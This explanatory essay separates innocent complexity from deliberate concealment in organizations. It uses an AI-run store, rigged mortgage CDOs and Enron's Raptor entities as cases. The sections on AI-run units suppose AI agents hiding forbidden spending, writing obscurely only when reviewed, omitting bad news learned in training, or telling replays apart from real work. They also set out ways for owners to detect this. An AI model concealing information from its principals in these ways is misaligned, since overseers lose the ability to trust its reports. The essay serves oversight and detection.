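# Innocent complexity and deliberate concealment: why AI-run organizations are hard to understand, and how to tell

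## Why an organization can be hard to understand

A company answers to its owners and board, an agency to a legislature, and a bank to its regulator. Economists call the person or body an organization answers to its principal. An organization is opaque when its principal cannot find out what it does or why. This can have several causes. The work may be inherently complex, meaning that nobody could simplify it without doing it worse, and so even a skilled reader who sees everything cannot follow it. There may be more material than the available readers can get through. The organization may be guarding a trade secret from competitors. Or it may be hiding something from the principal, which is concealment. Auditors, courts and regulators have long had to tell these causes apart. They now have to do the same for AI-run organizations, meaning firms, agencies or units in which AI systems do most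 of the work and make most of the routine decisions.

One such unit is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells snacks, candles and books. Its manager, Luna, is an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own) built on Anthropic's Claude model. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to run the business and manage its two human employees. Some of what followed was puzzling. Luna told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, though the shop sells no tea. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) relays this from Andon Labs and also lists missing price tags and repeated over-ordering of candles. By mid-August 2026, Luna had dismissed a worker who was late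 for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal.

Andon Labs' founders say that they monitor every interaction, so they can presumably read the calls in which the tea came up. A transcript will show that Luna's statement was false, but not why Luna made it. The obvious explanation is a mistake, since language models often make confident errors of this kind. Luna could also have been covering for a purchase that the owners would have disliked, though nobody has suggested this. The owner of one shop can check the stockroom for tea, but the owner of five hundred such shops would have many puzzling statements and a limited budget for investigating them, and would want to know how much suspicion a statement deserves just for being puzzling.

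### Burrell's three forms

Much of the vocabulary for explaining why an organization is hard to understand comes from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell on machine-learning algorithms, which turn data into results such as a credit score or a spam label. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) summarizes the paper plainly.

Burrell's intentional opacity occurs when the people who run a system keep its workings secret. Google guards its PageRank formula partly because rivals would copy it and partly because website owners would manipulate their rankings. Illiterate opacity occurs when readers lack the skill to understand code. If Google published all its code, most people still would not understand it, though nobody would have intended their difficulty. Intrinsic opacity comes from a mismatch between machine-learned procedures and human reasoning. A learning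 system derives its rules from examples, possibly billions of them with thousands of properties each, and changes the rules as it trains. The output can be useful even when nobody, including the engineers, can restate the rules in terms that a person would reason with.

Philosophical Disquisitions also classifies the sprawling software that large teams piece together from older code as intrinsically opaque. This seems to be opacity of scale instead, because an expert could read any part of the software but would not have time to read all of it. Opacity of scale is the kind to expect when AI staff write faster than people read.

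Each form of opacity calls for a different remedy. Against secrecy, lawmakers can change the rules that permit it, or appoint auditors to inspect the system in confidence, much as regulators inspect pharmaceuticals. A reader who lacks training needs education or an expert interpreter. For intrinsic opacity, Philosophical Disquisitions finds no remedy except to redesign the system so that it does not depend on procedures people cannot interpret, which is hard once everyone relies on it. The Oxford law professor Cofone is more optimistic in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay with a very similar three-way division. He argues that engineers who cannot explain a single output can still describe what data went in, what the error rates are and how they tested the system. A principal who misjudges the form can waste effort on the wrong remedy, such as hiring an expert interpreter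 when the board cannot get the files, or suing for files that nobody can interpret.

### Harmless secrets and disclosure that hides

Burrell's scheme sorts opacity by its source, which does not settle whether anyone is at fault. A firm that keeps its pricing formula a trade secret does so intentionally, but to shut out competitors, and it can show the formula to its board or to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing anything. A tax office that will not publish how it selects returns for audit is in the same position. Secrecy becomes concealment when it is aimed at the principal. The same secret can shut out both outsiders and the principal, and the organization will naturally cite the legitimate purpose. Cofone suggests answering every "we can't tell you" with "why not?" and asking what the specific disclosure would compromise. A claim that the system is proprietary may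 justify withholding source code, but not an error rate.

Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, distinguishes three strategies for keeping a system closed. Real secrecy puts a barrier, such as a password, in front of the content. Legal secrecy obliges those who know the content to keep quiet, as bank employees must about customers' balances. Obfuscation is used when secrecy has failed. For example, a firm that has to answer a request for information may deliver 30 million pages and leave the investigator to search them. Pasquale calls the result of all three "opacity", which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

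The word "remediable" excludes whatever nobody could make plainer, so inherent complexity falls outside Pasquale's term. He is arguing against people like Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who described modern markets as "unredeemably opaque" even to regulators. If Greenspan is right, regulators may as well stand back. Pasquale asks whether financiers keep their dealings opaque in order to frustrate regulation, which would be a reason for regulators to step in. He also proposes that when financiers respond to disclosure requirements with more complicated transactions, regulators should limit the complication unless it makes the transactions substantially more efficient. This rule is useful because regulators can apply it without knowing the financiers' motives. It can't establish that the complication is deliberate, though, since remediable problems are often innocent,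 as with a badly kept filing system in which usually nobody is hiding anything.

The 30 million pages point to a further complication, which is that disclosure can itself produce opacity. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, separate the visibility of information from the transparency of an organization. Information is visible when someone has recorded and stored it, when someone with authority has approved its release, and when outsiders can find and interpret it without exhausting effort. An organization is transparent when outsiders can follow the chain of decisions that led to an outcome. The usual assumption is that more visibility brings more transparency. Stohl and colleagues propose that beyond some point it brings less, because the important items sink among the rest. (The curve is a conjecture. They argue from examples and measure nothing.)

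They describe two ways for this to happen. In inadvertent opacity, nobody plans to overwhelm readers, but digital tools make it easy to record and send everything, and readers tire and stop looking. In strategic opacity, an actor required to disclose information releases so much that readers spend their time on trivia and miss the item the actor wants to hide. The documents could be identical in both cases, so a principal who studies only the documents may never learn which kind of opacity it is. It is more promising to investigate who decided how much to include, whether that person knew what the documents contained, and whether an index once existed.

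The same difficulty arises earlier when information is never recorded. Stohl and colleagues give the example of organizers who deliberately leave some of the expected attendees out of a meeting. If the minutes do not note their absence, nobody can reconstruct the exclusion afterwards, and the gap looks the same whether the minute-taker was careless or following instructions.

They add that strategic opacity is "not necessarily problematic", because vagueness can hold together a group whose members would disagree about a precise statement. This is a fair reason for vagueness in a coalition or a mission statement, but a poor one for being vague with a principal who is entitled to the answer.

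### Whether inscrutability is always a choice

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable and that policy should stop conceding that some must be. He reasons that the people in control of a system decided it was adequate for its purpose, and that an outsider can examine their reasons even without being able to understand the mechanism. The outsider can ask what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they tested the result. If design records are unavailable, the outsider can measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

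Kroll argues in a footnote that complexity is also a choice, since aircraft systems are very complex and still come with robust guarantees of safety. He says controllers who apply machine learning to a pile of data without asking what it should capture have chosen their own ignorance, "perhaps one born of laziness", and he calls1 it malpractice to deploy inadequate technology in this way.

Cofone's main case supports the part about measuring outcomes. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after an acute illness, and managers pressed clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, roughly nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed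 were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the same reversal rate cannot be assumed for all denials. Still, anyone with access to the company's records could have produced all these figures by simple counting, without examining the model. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials and documents on its internal AI review board. Cofone concludes that the company had resisted because disclosure would have revealed what the system was doing. That may be so, but the order does not establish it, because a court can compel disclosure without determining why a party resisted.

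Kroll is right that a principal facing an impenetrable system always has something to ask for, and that "nobody can understand it" is rarely a complete answer. A controller who can produce neither tests nor design records has at the least neglected a duty. But choosing an opaque system doesn't prove an intent to conceal. Two firms might buy the same system, whose individual decisions nobody can trace, one for its speed and low price and the other because its decisions can't be traced. Kroll's argument makes both firms responsible but doesn't distinguish them. The missing question is when a complex algorithm represents what the principal would have chosen and when it reflects the agent's own incentives. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) examines this question in a formal model of a principal who regulates an agent's prediction algorithm. One of its examples is a lender whose risk model underestimates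 credit risk, which lets the lender borrow more.

AI-run units also challenge one of Kroll's premises, that people design and build all software and responsible organizations leave traces of their decisions. Luna itself wrote the policy that it later forgot. The record of why such a rule was made is whatever Luna wrote down at the time, so an owner who doubts Luna's reasons has to rely on Luna's own account of them. Kroll's point about responsibility still applies indirectly, because people put Luna in charge.

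### What "deliberate" means when the staff are AI systems

With human staff, investigators look for intent in emails and testimony. It is unclear whether AI systems have intentions in the same sense, but a principal does not need to settle that question. Opacity counts as concealment when it arises or persists because it stops the principal from learning something. The working test is whether the opacity would exist if the principal were not looking.

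Suppose two AI agents exchange messages in a shorthand that no manager can read. If they use it because it is quicker, they would use it even if no one were monitoring them, and the opacity is innocent. A trade secret is innocent by the same test, since the firm would keep it from competitors whether or not its own board asked about it. Now suppose the agents write unclearly only about spending the owner has forbidden, and only when they have reason to expect a reader. Efficiency cannot explain that pattern. Luna's false claim about tea would count as an error on this test if similar claims appeared at random across harmless subjects, in both reviewed and unreviewed calls. It would look much worse if the false claims clustered around purchases the owners had ruled out.

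A muddle can begin innocently and persist because the unit finds it useful. In that case, it is better to ask whether the unit would have cleared up the muddle if the information it obscured had been welcome. Training can also produce unplanned concealment. If the people who graded an AI system's reports during training preferred those without bad news, the system may keep omitting bad news long after the graders have gone. The omissions arose because someone was judging the reports, and they keep the present owner from learning something, so they meet the definition of concealment. The blame would seem to fall on whoever trained or deployed the system, or on a human manager who instructed AI staff to leave things out.

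An owner can run AI staff through the same week of work twice, which no employer can do with people. Kroll maintains that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness. If they have done so, the owner can replay identical tasks, announce a review in some runs but not in others, and compare the records. This would take many runs, because a difference between two of them could be chance. The comparison fails if the system can distinguish a replay from real work, or if it acts as though it is being watched even when no review is announced.

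### How much suspicion opacity deserves

Bayes' rule gives the owner of the five hundred shops a way to put a number on suspicion. It multiplies the odds of concealment before a piece of evidence by the likelihood ratio, that is, how many times more often the sign appears in organizations that conceal than in those that do not:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{concealing})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{honest})}$$

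Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of AI-run units conceal something from their principals. 90% of the concealers look opaque, and so do 60% of the honest units, because their work is complicated. Suppose also that some further sign is 20 times as common among opaque concealers (60%) as among opaque honest units (3%). For 10,000 units, the counts are as follows.

| Invented example | Concealing | Honest | Share concealing |
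|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Units that look opaque | 180 | 5,880 | about 3% |
| Opaque units with the further sign | 108 | about 176 | about 38% |

Opacity raises the probability of concealment from 2% to about 3%, which hardly justifies an inquiry. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and because 60% of honest units also look opaque, the ratio could not exceed about 1.7 even if every concealer did. In a line of work where only 5% of honest units looked opaque, the same observation would raise the probability to about 27%. The owner therefore needs a baseline for how opaque honest organizations doing the same work are before drawing conclusions about a unit that is hard to follow. Signs that honest complexity rarely produces are more useful evidence.

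Even with such a sign, a probability of 38% means that most of the units it picks out are honest, so it gives the owner strong grounds for an inspection but not for an accusation. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If 10% of units concealed something, the same two observations would bring the probability to about 77%. The factor of 20 also has to hold among units that already look opaque. If two signs usually occur together, an owner who multiplies their ratios as if they were independent will count the same evidence twice.

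A real owner could estimate the rate among honest units by fully auditing a random sample of units, whether or not they looked suspicious. The rate among concealers is much harder to estimate. If 2% of units are concealers, a sample of one hundred would contain about two of them, and the audit might miss both.

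## Mortgage securities: how much of the opacity was fraud

Collapsed markets also show how opacity and concealment go together, because researchers and courts spend years afterward finding out what was in them. Before 2008, banks sold investors trillions of dollars of securities made from home loans. The investors were entitled to know what they owned, but few could tell. Much of their difficulty had innocent causes, and some came from false statements about the loans. Economists and computer scientists have since shown that, in theory, a seller could also have hidden bad loans in securities whose contents were completely public.

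### From home loans to a CDO-squared

To sell home loans, a bank first moves a few thousand of them into a special-purpose entity, a separate company that exists only to hold them. This keeps the loans apart from the bank's other business, so investors have only the loans to judge. (Enron used such entities to hide losses.) The entity pays the bank with money it raises by selling mortgage-backed securities, which are claims on the borrowers' repayments.

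The entity ranks the claims in layers called tranches instead of making them equal shares, which would each be about as risky as the average loan. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the junior one is worthless. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates this with two bonds that each pay $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. If the defaults are independent, a junior $1 claim on the pair fails when at least one bond defaults, which happens 19% of the time. The senior $1 claim fails only when both default, which happens 1% of the time.

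A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, applies the same procedure to tranches of many mortgage securities instead of loans, and a CDO-squared applies it to tranches of CDOs. In the two-bond example, a banker could pool the junior claims from two separate pairs and issue new senior and junior claims on the pool. The new senior claim fails only if both pooled junior claims fail, which happens 3.6% of the time, so it is safer than the original bonds even though the pooled claims are riskier than those bonds.

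Each round adds to what a careful investor has to read. In his Bank of England speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009) put the length of a typical prospectus at 200 pages for a mortgage security and 300 for a CDO or CDO-squared. An investor in a CDO built from 150 mortgage securities would therefore have 30,300 pages to read. For a CDO-squared built from 125 CDO tranches, Haldane gave a total of 1,125,000,300 pages.

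That total is wrong because his formula multiplies the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage prospectuses when it should add them. The correct sum is 300 + 125 × (300 + 150 × 200), or about 3.8 million pages. At two minutes a page and 2,000 working hours a year, one reader would still need 63 years, so Haldane's point stands, and the opacity here comes from scale.

### Wrong ratings without a lie

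Investors who could not read the documents relied on credit ratings, which agencies such as Moody's and Fitch produced with statistical models. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) uses simple arithmetic to show how a small, honest mistake in such a model could do enormous damage. In its example, 100 mortgages each have a 5% chance of default, independent of one another. A tranche that fails if ten or more of them default has a 2.8% chance of failing. If 100 such tranches are pooled, a second-round tranche that fails if ten or more of those fail has a 0.05% chance of failing.

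If the true default probability is 6%, the first tranche fails 7.75% of the time and the second-round tranche 24.7%. An analyst who misjudged the loans' default probability by one percentage point would misjudge the security's by a factor of nearly 500.

Coval and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation, with 40 pools of 100 bonds and some correlation between defaults within each pool. They built a CDO-squared from the middle tranches of the 40 pools. Its middle tranche qualified for the top rating, AAA, if 5% of the bonds defaulted over five years. At 7.5% it qualified only for BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and at 10% it lost half of its expected payoff. Most of the fragility came from pooling the tranches a second time, since the senior tranches of the first-round CDOs lost only about 0.01% of their expected payoff at the 10% default rate.

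The agencies had little chance of being precise. Subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit records, were too new to have a long default history. Pools often held loans from the same regions and years, so the loans tended to fail together. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgage, credit card and car loan securities. It later admitted that a bug in one of its models had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of structured products.

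Coval and colleagues report that in March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, learned on a call with Fitch that the agency's model assumed constantly rising house prices. Anyone could have discovered this flaw by asking, without reading a prospectus. Moody's had earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, which gave it a reason not to search hard for such errors. But that reason to be careless isn't evidence that Moody's lied, and the arithmetic shows that ratings could be badly wrong even if no one did.

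### Opacity that suits both sides

The economists Dang, Gorton and Holmström go further in their working paper *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2012), and argue that investors can be better off when nobody looks closely. They focus on debt that people use almost like money, passing it on quickly without haggling over its value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool of loans is worth 100 nine times out of ten and 80 otherwise, and that a bank sells a claim to the first 82. The claim pays 81.8 on average. A buyer who could find out in advance which pools were bad would avoid overpaying by 1.8 one time in ten, saving an average of 0.18 per claim. If an investigation costs 1, it isn't worth the money, and everyone trades at 81.8 without knowing which pools are bad. If it cost only 0.1, some buyers would investigate and turn down the bad claims. The remaining buyers would then offer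 less or stay away, for fear of getting the claims the informed buyers had refused, so making the pool easier to inspect would make an honest claim harder to sell.

The arrangement fails when bad news arrives. If the bad case becomes a pool worth 60 and its probability rises to 40%, the claim pays 73.2 on average, and an investigation now saves a buyer about 5.3. Everyone then has a reason to investigate but few are able to, so trading stops. Dang and colleagues offer this as an account of financial crises, so they are not defending opaque securities in all circumstances.

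Opacity of this sort keeps investors from learning something, but it differs from concealment because the seller is ignorant too, and both sides would accept the arrangement in advance. Once the seller has privately inspected the loans, only the buyer is ignorant, and the seller can exploit that. An investigator who hears this defence should therefore find out what the seller knew at the time of the sale.

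### Hiding bad loans in public

Older economic theory suggests that buyers can be protected even when a bank knows more than they do. The bank can sell them the senior tranche, whose value depends little on the bank's private knowledge, and keep the junior tranche as a sign of confidence. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, show that this protection can fail when a bank sells many CDOs at once.

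In the paper's model, the seller has N classes of loans, such as loans made in New Jersey to borrowers within a certain range of credit scores. In a good class, each loan defaults with a probability of one half. In a bad class, called a lemon, every loan defaults. The buyer knows that between 0 and 2n classes are bad, but only the seller knows which ones. The seller builds M pools, each with D loans from D different classes, and sells a product based on each pool. In the simplest version, the product pays a fixed sum unless defaults in its pool pass a threshold, in which case it pays nothing. Every buyer can see which classes are in each pool.

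Suppose there are 4,000 classes of loans and 1,000 pools of 400 loans each. A pool without bad loans should have about 200 defaults, with a standard deviation of 10, so a product that fails above 230 defaults will fail about 0.1% of the time. If 100 of the classes are bad and the seller fills the pools at random, a typical pool gets about ten bad loans. This raises the expected number of defaults to 205, but the product still fails less than 1% of the time, so random pooling makes the bad loans nearly harmless.

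The seller can do better by filling the pools unevenly. Putting sixty bad loans in one pool raises its expected defaults to 230, and the product based on that pool then fails about half the time. The seller can rig a minority of the pools this way and leave slightly fewer bad loans in the rest. Buyers who assume the loans were assigned at random will overpay for the rigged pools, and the seller can blame the losses on bad luck.

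A buyer with unlimited computing power would catch this without knowing which classes are bad, by checking for every possible group of classes whether some set of pools contains too many of them. But with 4,000 classes, the number of groups of 200 has more than 300 digits. To look for a faster method, one can draw the portfolio as a network, with a dot for each class, a dot for each pool, and a line wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. Rigging leaves a patch with unusually many lines in an otherwise random network. Computer scientists call the search for such a patch the planted dense subgraph problem. They believe no efficient method solves it for certain ranges of sizes, and some have proposed codes whose security would depend on its difficulty.

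Arora and colleagues measure the damage as a "lemon cost", which is how much the expected payout falls when the number of bad classes rises from zero to its maximum of 2n and the seller places them as profitably as possible. The table applies their formulas to the example with n = 100. One unit is what a class pays if none of its loans default. The formulas give growth rates without constant factors, so the results are only illustrative.

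| What the seller offers | Formula | Lemon cost |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $n$ | 100 |
| All-or-nothing CDOs, random pools | $nN/(M\sqrt{D})$ | 20 |
| All-or-nothing CDOs, rigged pools | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ | 200 |
| Ordinary tranched CDOs, random pools | $nN/(MD)$ | 1 |
| Ordinary tranched CDOs, rigged pools | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ | 10 |

With all-or-nothing products, honest pooling cuts the cost of the bad loans to a fifth, while rigged pooling doubles it. Ordinary tranches are much less dangerous, since they lose value gradually as defaults mount. Even when rigged, they cost buyers far less here than the plain loans would. The argument that CDOs can be worse than no CDOs therefore depends on the all-or-nothing design. Arora and colleagues reply that real products often behave this way, because even a small loss can set off a downgrade, a fall in price and lawsuits. They also find that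 re-pooling makes rigging far more profitable. With suitable sizes, an all-or-nothing CDO-squared has almost no lemon cost if the pools are random, but it can lose about half the expected value of the whole portfolio if they are rigged.

Honest sellers suffer as well, because they have no simple way to prove that their pools are clean. In one worked example, the seller values a loan worth $1 at 90 cents because it would rather have cash. Selling one well-designed CDO costs this seller about 1% of what the portfolio would be worth with no bad classes, while selling the loans directly costs about 6.2%. If the seller has to issue many CDOs and buyers cannot check them, buyers assume the worst, and the cost of selling CDOs rises to about 8.5%, close to the 9% cost of selling nothing. An honest seller in this position would gladly pay to be checked, so turning down a cheap, confidential check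 is some grounds for suspicion.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns portfolios that grow without limit, and it does not establish how large a real one must be before checking becomes infeasible. The portfolio in the table is probably small enough to check. Suppose 100 classes are bad and the seller puts 60 bad loans into each of 50 pools. Two honest pools would have about 40 classes in common, and two rigged pools about 66. A computer could quickly compare all 499,500 pairs of pools, and the rigged pairs would stand out. Arora and colleagues describe this test and restrict their result to sizes at which it fails. If the seller had 200 bad classes, the overlap between rigged pools would fall to about 48, and the buyer would need subtler statistics.

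Keith Irwin, a reader, raised a similar objection in the comments on Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a popular account of the result. He pointed out that people often solve supposedly intractable problems at the sizes that occur in practice, and that a buyer may need only an approximate price. Barak, who co-wrote the paper, conceded that he and his colleagues had not thoroughly studied the derivatives actually on the market. He expected the complications of real derivatives to make detection harder, and noted that practitioners relied on simple simulations, which would miss a rigged pool in any case.

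A seller who rigged pools before 2008 would probably have escaped detection for much more ordinary reasons than the theorem. Sellers did not publish the contents of all their pools, and the rating agencies did not look for overlaps. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the detection methods they survey need access that only law enforcement would have had.

The theorem also rests on an unproved assumption. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary that accompanied a shorter version of the paper, notes that this assumption is less standard than the conjecture that P differs from NP, and that it could be false. The theorem needs a stronger assumption because a problem can be very hard in its worst cases but easy in most others, and a seller needs typical cases to be hard. Later work has made the assumption more credible without proving it. In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph*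 (2023), Jones, Potechin and colleagues proved that a powerful family of algorithms fails on a closely related problem.

Rigging is easier to detect after the losses have occurred. In the basic model, every loan in a bad class defaults, so an investigator can identify the bad classes and check whether they were concentrated in certain pools. But if good classes have default rates anywhere between 20% and 80%, and bad classes between 50% and 80%, half of the good classes look just like bad ones, and the rigging may never be detected. Arora and colleagues can prove this only for a modified version of their model, so Princeton CITP's statement that a buyer who has lost money cannot prove tampering is too strong.

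Arora and colleagues propose products whose payout a seller could shift only by moving many bad loans, which would make the rigging dense enough to find. They leave the construction of such products to a future paper. They also suggest letting a trusted public body supply the random numbers that decide which loan goes into which pool. But real pools have to satisfy many constraints, so a seller often cannot fill them purely at random and might create a suspicious cluster without knowing it.

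The owner of many AI-run shops could borrow the second idea more easily than a bank could. If staff who know which transactions are embarrassing also decide how to group them in reports, they can spread the bad ones so thinly that no report looks unusual. The owner can remove that power by having transactions assigned to reports at random, without having to prove that anyone was using it.

### What investigators found in the loans

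Investors could not have learned much about a seller's honesty from overpricing alone. Even sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product could easily differ by 17%, according to earlier research that Arora and colleagues cite. Economists later found better evidence by comparing what sellers had told investors about individual loans with other records.

In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), Piskorski, Seru and Witkin matched the loan data given to investors with credit bureau records, which show whether a borrower had taken out a second mortgage on the same house and so had less to lose by defaulting. Depending on the measure, between 7% and 14% of loans came with false information about the borrower's stake in the house. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar loans. Securities from every reputable bank in the study contained false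 entries, which seem to have arisen late in the chain between lender and investor. Loan pools that contained them did not sell at a discount, so investors evidently had not noticed.

Griffin and Maturana, in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), used a wider measure, counting undisclosed second mortgages, landlords recorded as living in the house, and appraisals far above a statistical estimate of the house's value. About 48% of the loans had at least one of these signs, and those loans were about 50% more likely than the others to become delinquent. The wider measure probably includes more honest error, since an appraiser can be too optimistic without lying. Neither figure measures how much of the market's opacity was due to fraud, and a false entry in the data does not show whether the borrower, the broker, the lender or the bank was responsible.

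To get a sense of scale, suppose investors thought 5% of the loans would default, but 10% of the loans were misreported and defaulted 70% more often than the rest. The true default rate would be 5.35%. In the Marginal Revolution example, that would raise the failure rate of the second-round tranche from 0.05% to about 0.9%. With the wider measure, the default rate would be about 6.2%, and the tranche would fail more than a quarter of the time. Re-pooling magnifies lies and honest mistakes in the same way, so the size of the eventual loss is a poor guide to which of them caused it.

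These false statements also had little to do with the complexity of the securities. They concerned plain facts, such as whether the house had a second mortgage or the owner lived there. An investor who spent 63 years reading the prospectuses would not have found them, because the prospectuses repeated the false data and only an independent record of the same loans could expose it. Complexity may have helped hide the false statements by persuading investors that checking was hopeless, but a large fund that could get the credit files could have checked a sample of loans against them at modest expense.

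Fortune's *How CDO games blinded economists* (2010) helps explain why banks built so many layers. It relays an investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and NPR, which found that banks had created new CDOs to buy pieces of existing ones. This raised prices for a time and kept fees and bonuses flowing, but it later spread losses from one CDO to the next. An outsider would have seen strong demand without realizing that some of it came from CDOs the banks had created themselves. The extra layer benefited the banks but did not serve the original purpose of CDOs, which was to spread risk.

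The best-known accusation of outright deceit concerned Abacus, a CDO that Goldman Sachs sold in 2007. In a 2010 case, summarized in the shorter version of Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Goldman had worked with Paulson, an investor betting on a fall in mortgage securities, to select particularly bad mortgages for the deal. Two banks on the other side, ABN Amro and IKB, did not know how the mortgages had been chosen and lost almost $1 billion within a few months.

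The SEC complained that the marketing material for Abacus named an independent firm as the selector of the portfolio and left out Paulson's part. Goldman argued in its defence that the buyers had a list of the bonds and, as professional investors, could analyse them for themselves, and that a deal of this type always needs someone to bet against it. All of that was true, but it did not answer the complaint, because analysing the bonds would not have told the buyers who had picked them or what that person stood to gain.

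The SEC could establish this because it had the legal power to obtain internal emails and take testimony. Even so, it filed its case three years after the sale. Goldman settled in July 2010 for $550 million without admitting or denying the allegations, though it acknowledged that leaving out Paulson's role had been a mistake. In 2013 a jury found Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman employee who had worked on the deal, liable for misleading investors.

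## Enron: complexity built to hide losses

At Enron, a Houston energy company, the complicated structures themselves kept losses and debts out of the accounts, whereas most of the false statements in the mortgage market were simple ones inside complicated securities. On October 16, 2001, Enron announced an unexpected charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion cut in its shareholders' equity. Both came from deals with a partnership that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had created and run. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

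The most detailed early account is *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of three Enron directors. Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the October announcement. Winokur had chaired the finance committee that reviewed the deals, so he took no part in judging the board. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, dismissed the report as self-serving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. But the report's description of the deals is based largely on contracts and internal records, so it depends less on the directors' impartiality than their verdicts do.

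### How the first Raptor worked

Enron owned large stakes in other companies and counted changes in their value in its quarterly profits. By late 1999 the stakes had risen sharply, and Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, wanted to protect the gains. A company normally does this with a hedge, paying an outsider to bear any losses. Because Enron's stakes were too big and too hard to sell, an ordinary hedge wouldn't work, so its staff created four special-purpose entities called the Raptors to act as the outsider.

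Accounting rules allowed Enron to treat such an entity as independent only if an outside owner controlled it and kept at risk an investment equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. Fastow's partnership, LJM2, was the outside owner. The first Raptor, a company named Talon, started in April 2000 and worked as follows.

1. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash. Enron put in its own shares and rights to shares, worth about $537 million. It recorded them at about 35% less because Talon could not sell them for three years.
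2. Enron paid Talon $41 million for a put option, which gave it the right to sell Talon 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each in six months' time. The shares were trading at $68, so Enron was betting on a steep fall in its own stock.
3. In August the two sides ended the option early. Talon returned $4 million to Enron and paid LJM2 $41 million, so LJM2 had recovered its investment plus $11 million. Because the payment counted as a share of Talon's income, LJM2's original $30 million stayed on the books as capital at risk.
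4. Talon then agreed to cover Enron's losses on a set of investments with a face value of $734 million, in return for any gains.

When the investments fell, Talon owed Enron money, and Enron recorded the debt as income that cancelled the loss. But Talon had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, and Powers and colleagues conclude that Enron was "hedging with itself". Enron calculated that Talon could absorb $217 million in losses, of which $187 million was the gap between the shares' market value and their recorded value.

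The arrangement worked only while Enron's share price stayed high. In late 2000, the share price and the value of the investments both fell. The third Raptor was even weaker because it held stock in the same company whose losses it was supposed to cover. Each fall in that stock increased what the Raptor owed and reduced what it could pay.

In December 2000 Enron had the stronger Raptors guarantee the weaker ones for 45 days. By late March 2001 Enron faced a $504 million loss on what the Raptors owed it. Managers reduced the recorded loss to $36.6 million by pooling the Raptors' assets and promising them millions more Enron shares. They did not tell the board. Share prices kept falling, and Enron closed the Raptors in September, which led to the October charge.

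Over the Raptors' last five quarters, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without them, it would have reported $429 million. In the fourth quarter of 2000, it would have reported a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million.

In 1997 an earlier entity, Chewco, bought a pension fund's half of an investment partnership, which let Enron continue to keep the partnership's debts off its books. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside capital. Enron could find no investors, so it turned to Barclays Bank, which supplied $11.4 million under documents that let the bank call the money a loan and Enron call it equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. Part of the money was therefore never at risk, and Chewco failed the 3% test. When Enron corrected the error in 2001, its reported debt for each year from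 1997 to 2000 rose by between $561 million and $711 million.

### Whether each layer does any work

One way to test a complicated structure is to ask, for each layer, what removing it would change besides what readers of the accounts believe. In an honest structure, removing a layer would change who bears a risk, who controls an asset or who receives cash for a real service. The table applies this test to Talon.

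| Layer | Ordinary use | Effect in Talon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate company | Lets outsiders take on a defined risk | Let Enron record a claim on its own shares as income |
| LJM2's $30 million | Absorbs the first losses | Met the 3% rule on paper, though LJM2 had its money back before hedging began |
| Enron shares as capital | Lets a company contribute stock instead of cash | Left the losses with Enron |
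| Put option | Protects its owner against a falling price | Supplied the $41 million for LJM2, and covered only about the first $10 of a fall below $57.50 |
| Enron's promise, made in October 2000, to make good any fall in Talon's shares below $81 | Limits an investor's losses | Propped up Talon's apparent ability to pay Enron |

None of these layers moved the risk of the investments away from Enron. The put option did move cash, but to a partnership in which Fastow had an interest. Complexity in an old computer system or a badly kept archive usually builds up without anyone paying for it. Enron's complexity is much harder to explain innocently, because Enron paid about $41 million per Raptor for capital that was barely at risk and got the accounting effect in return.

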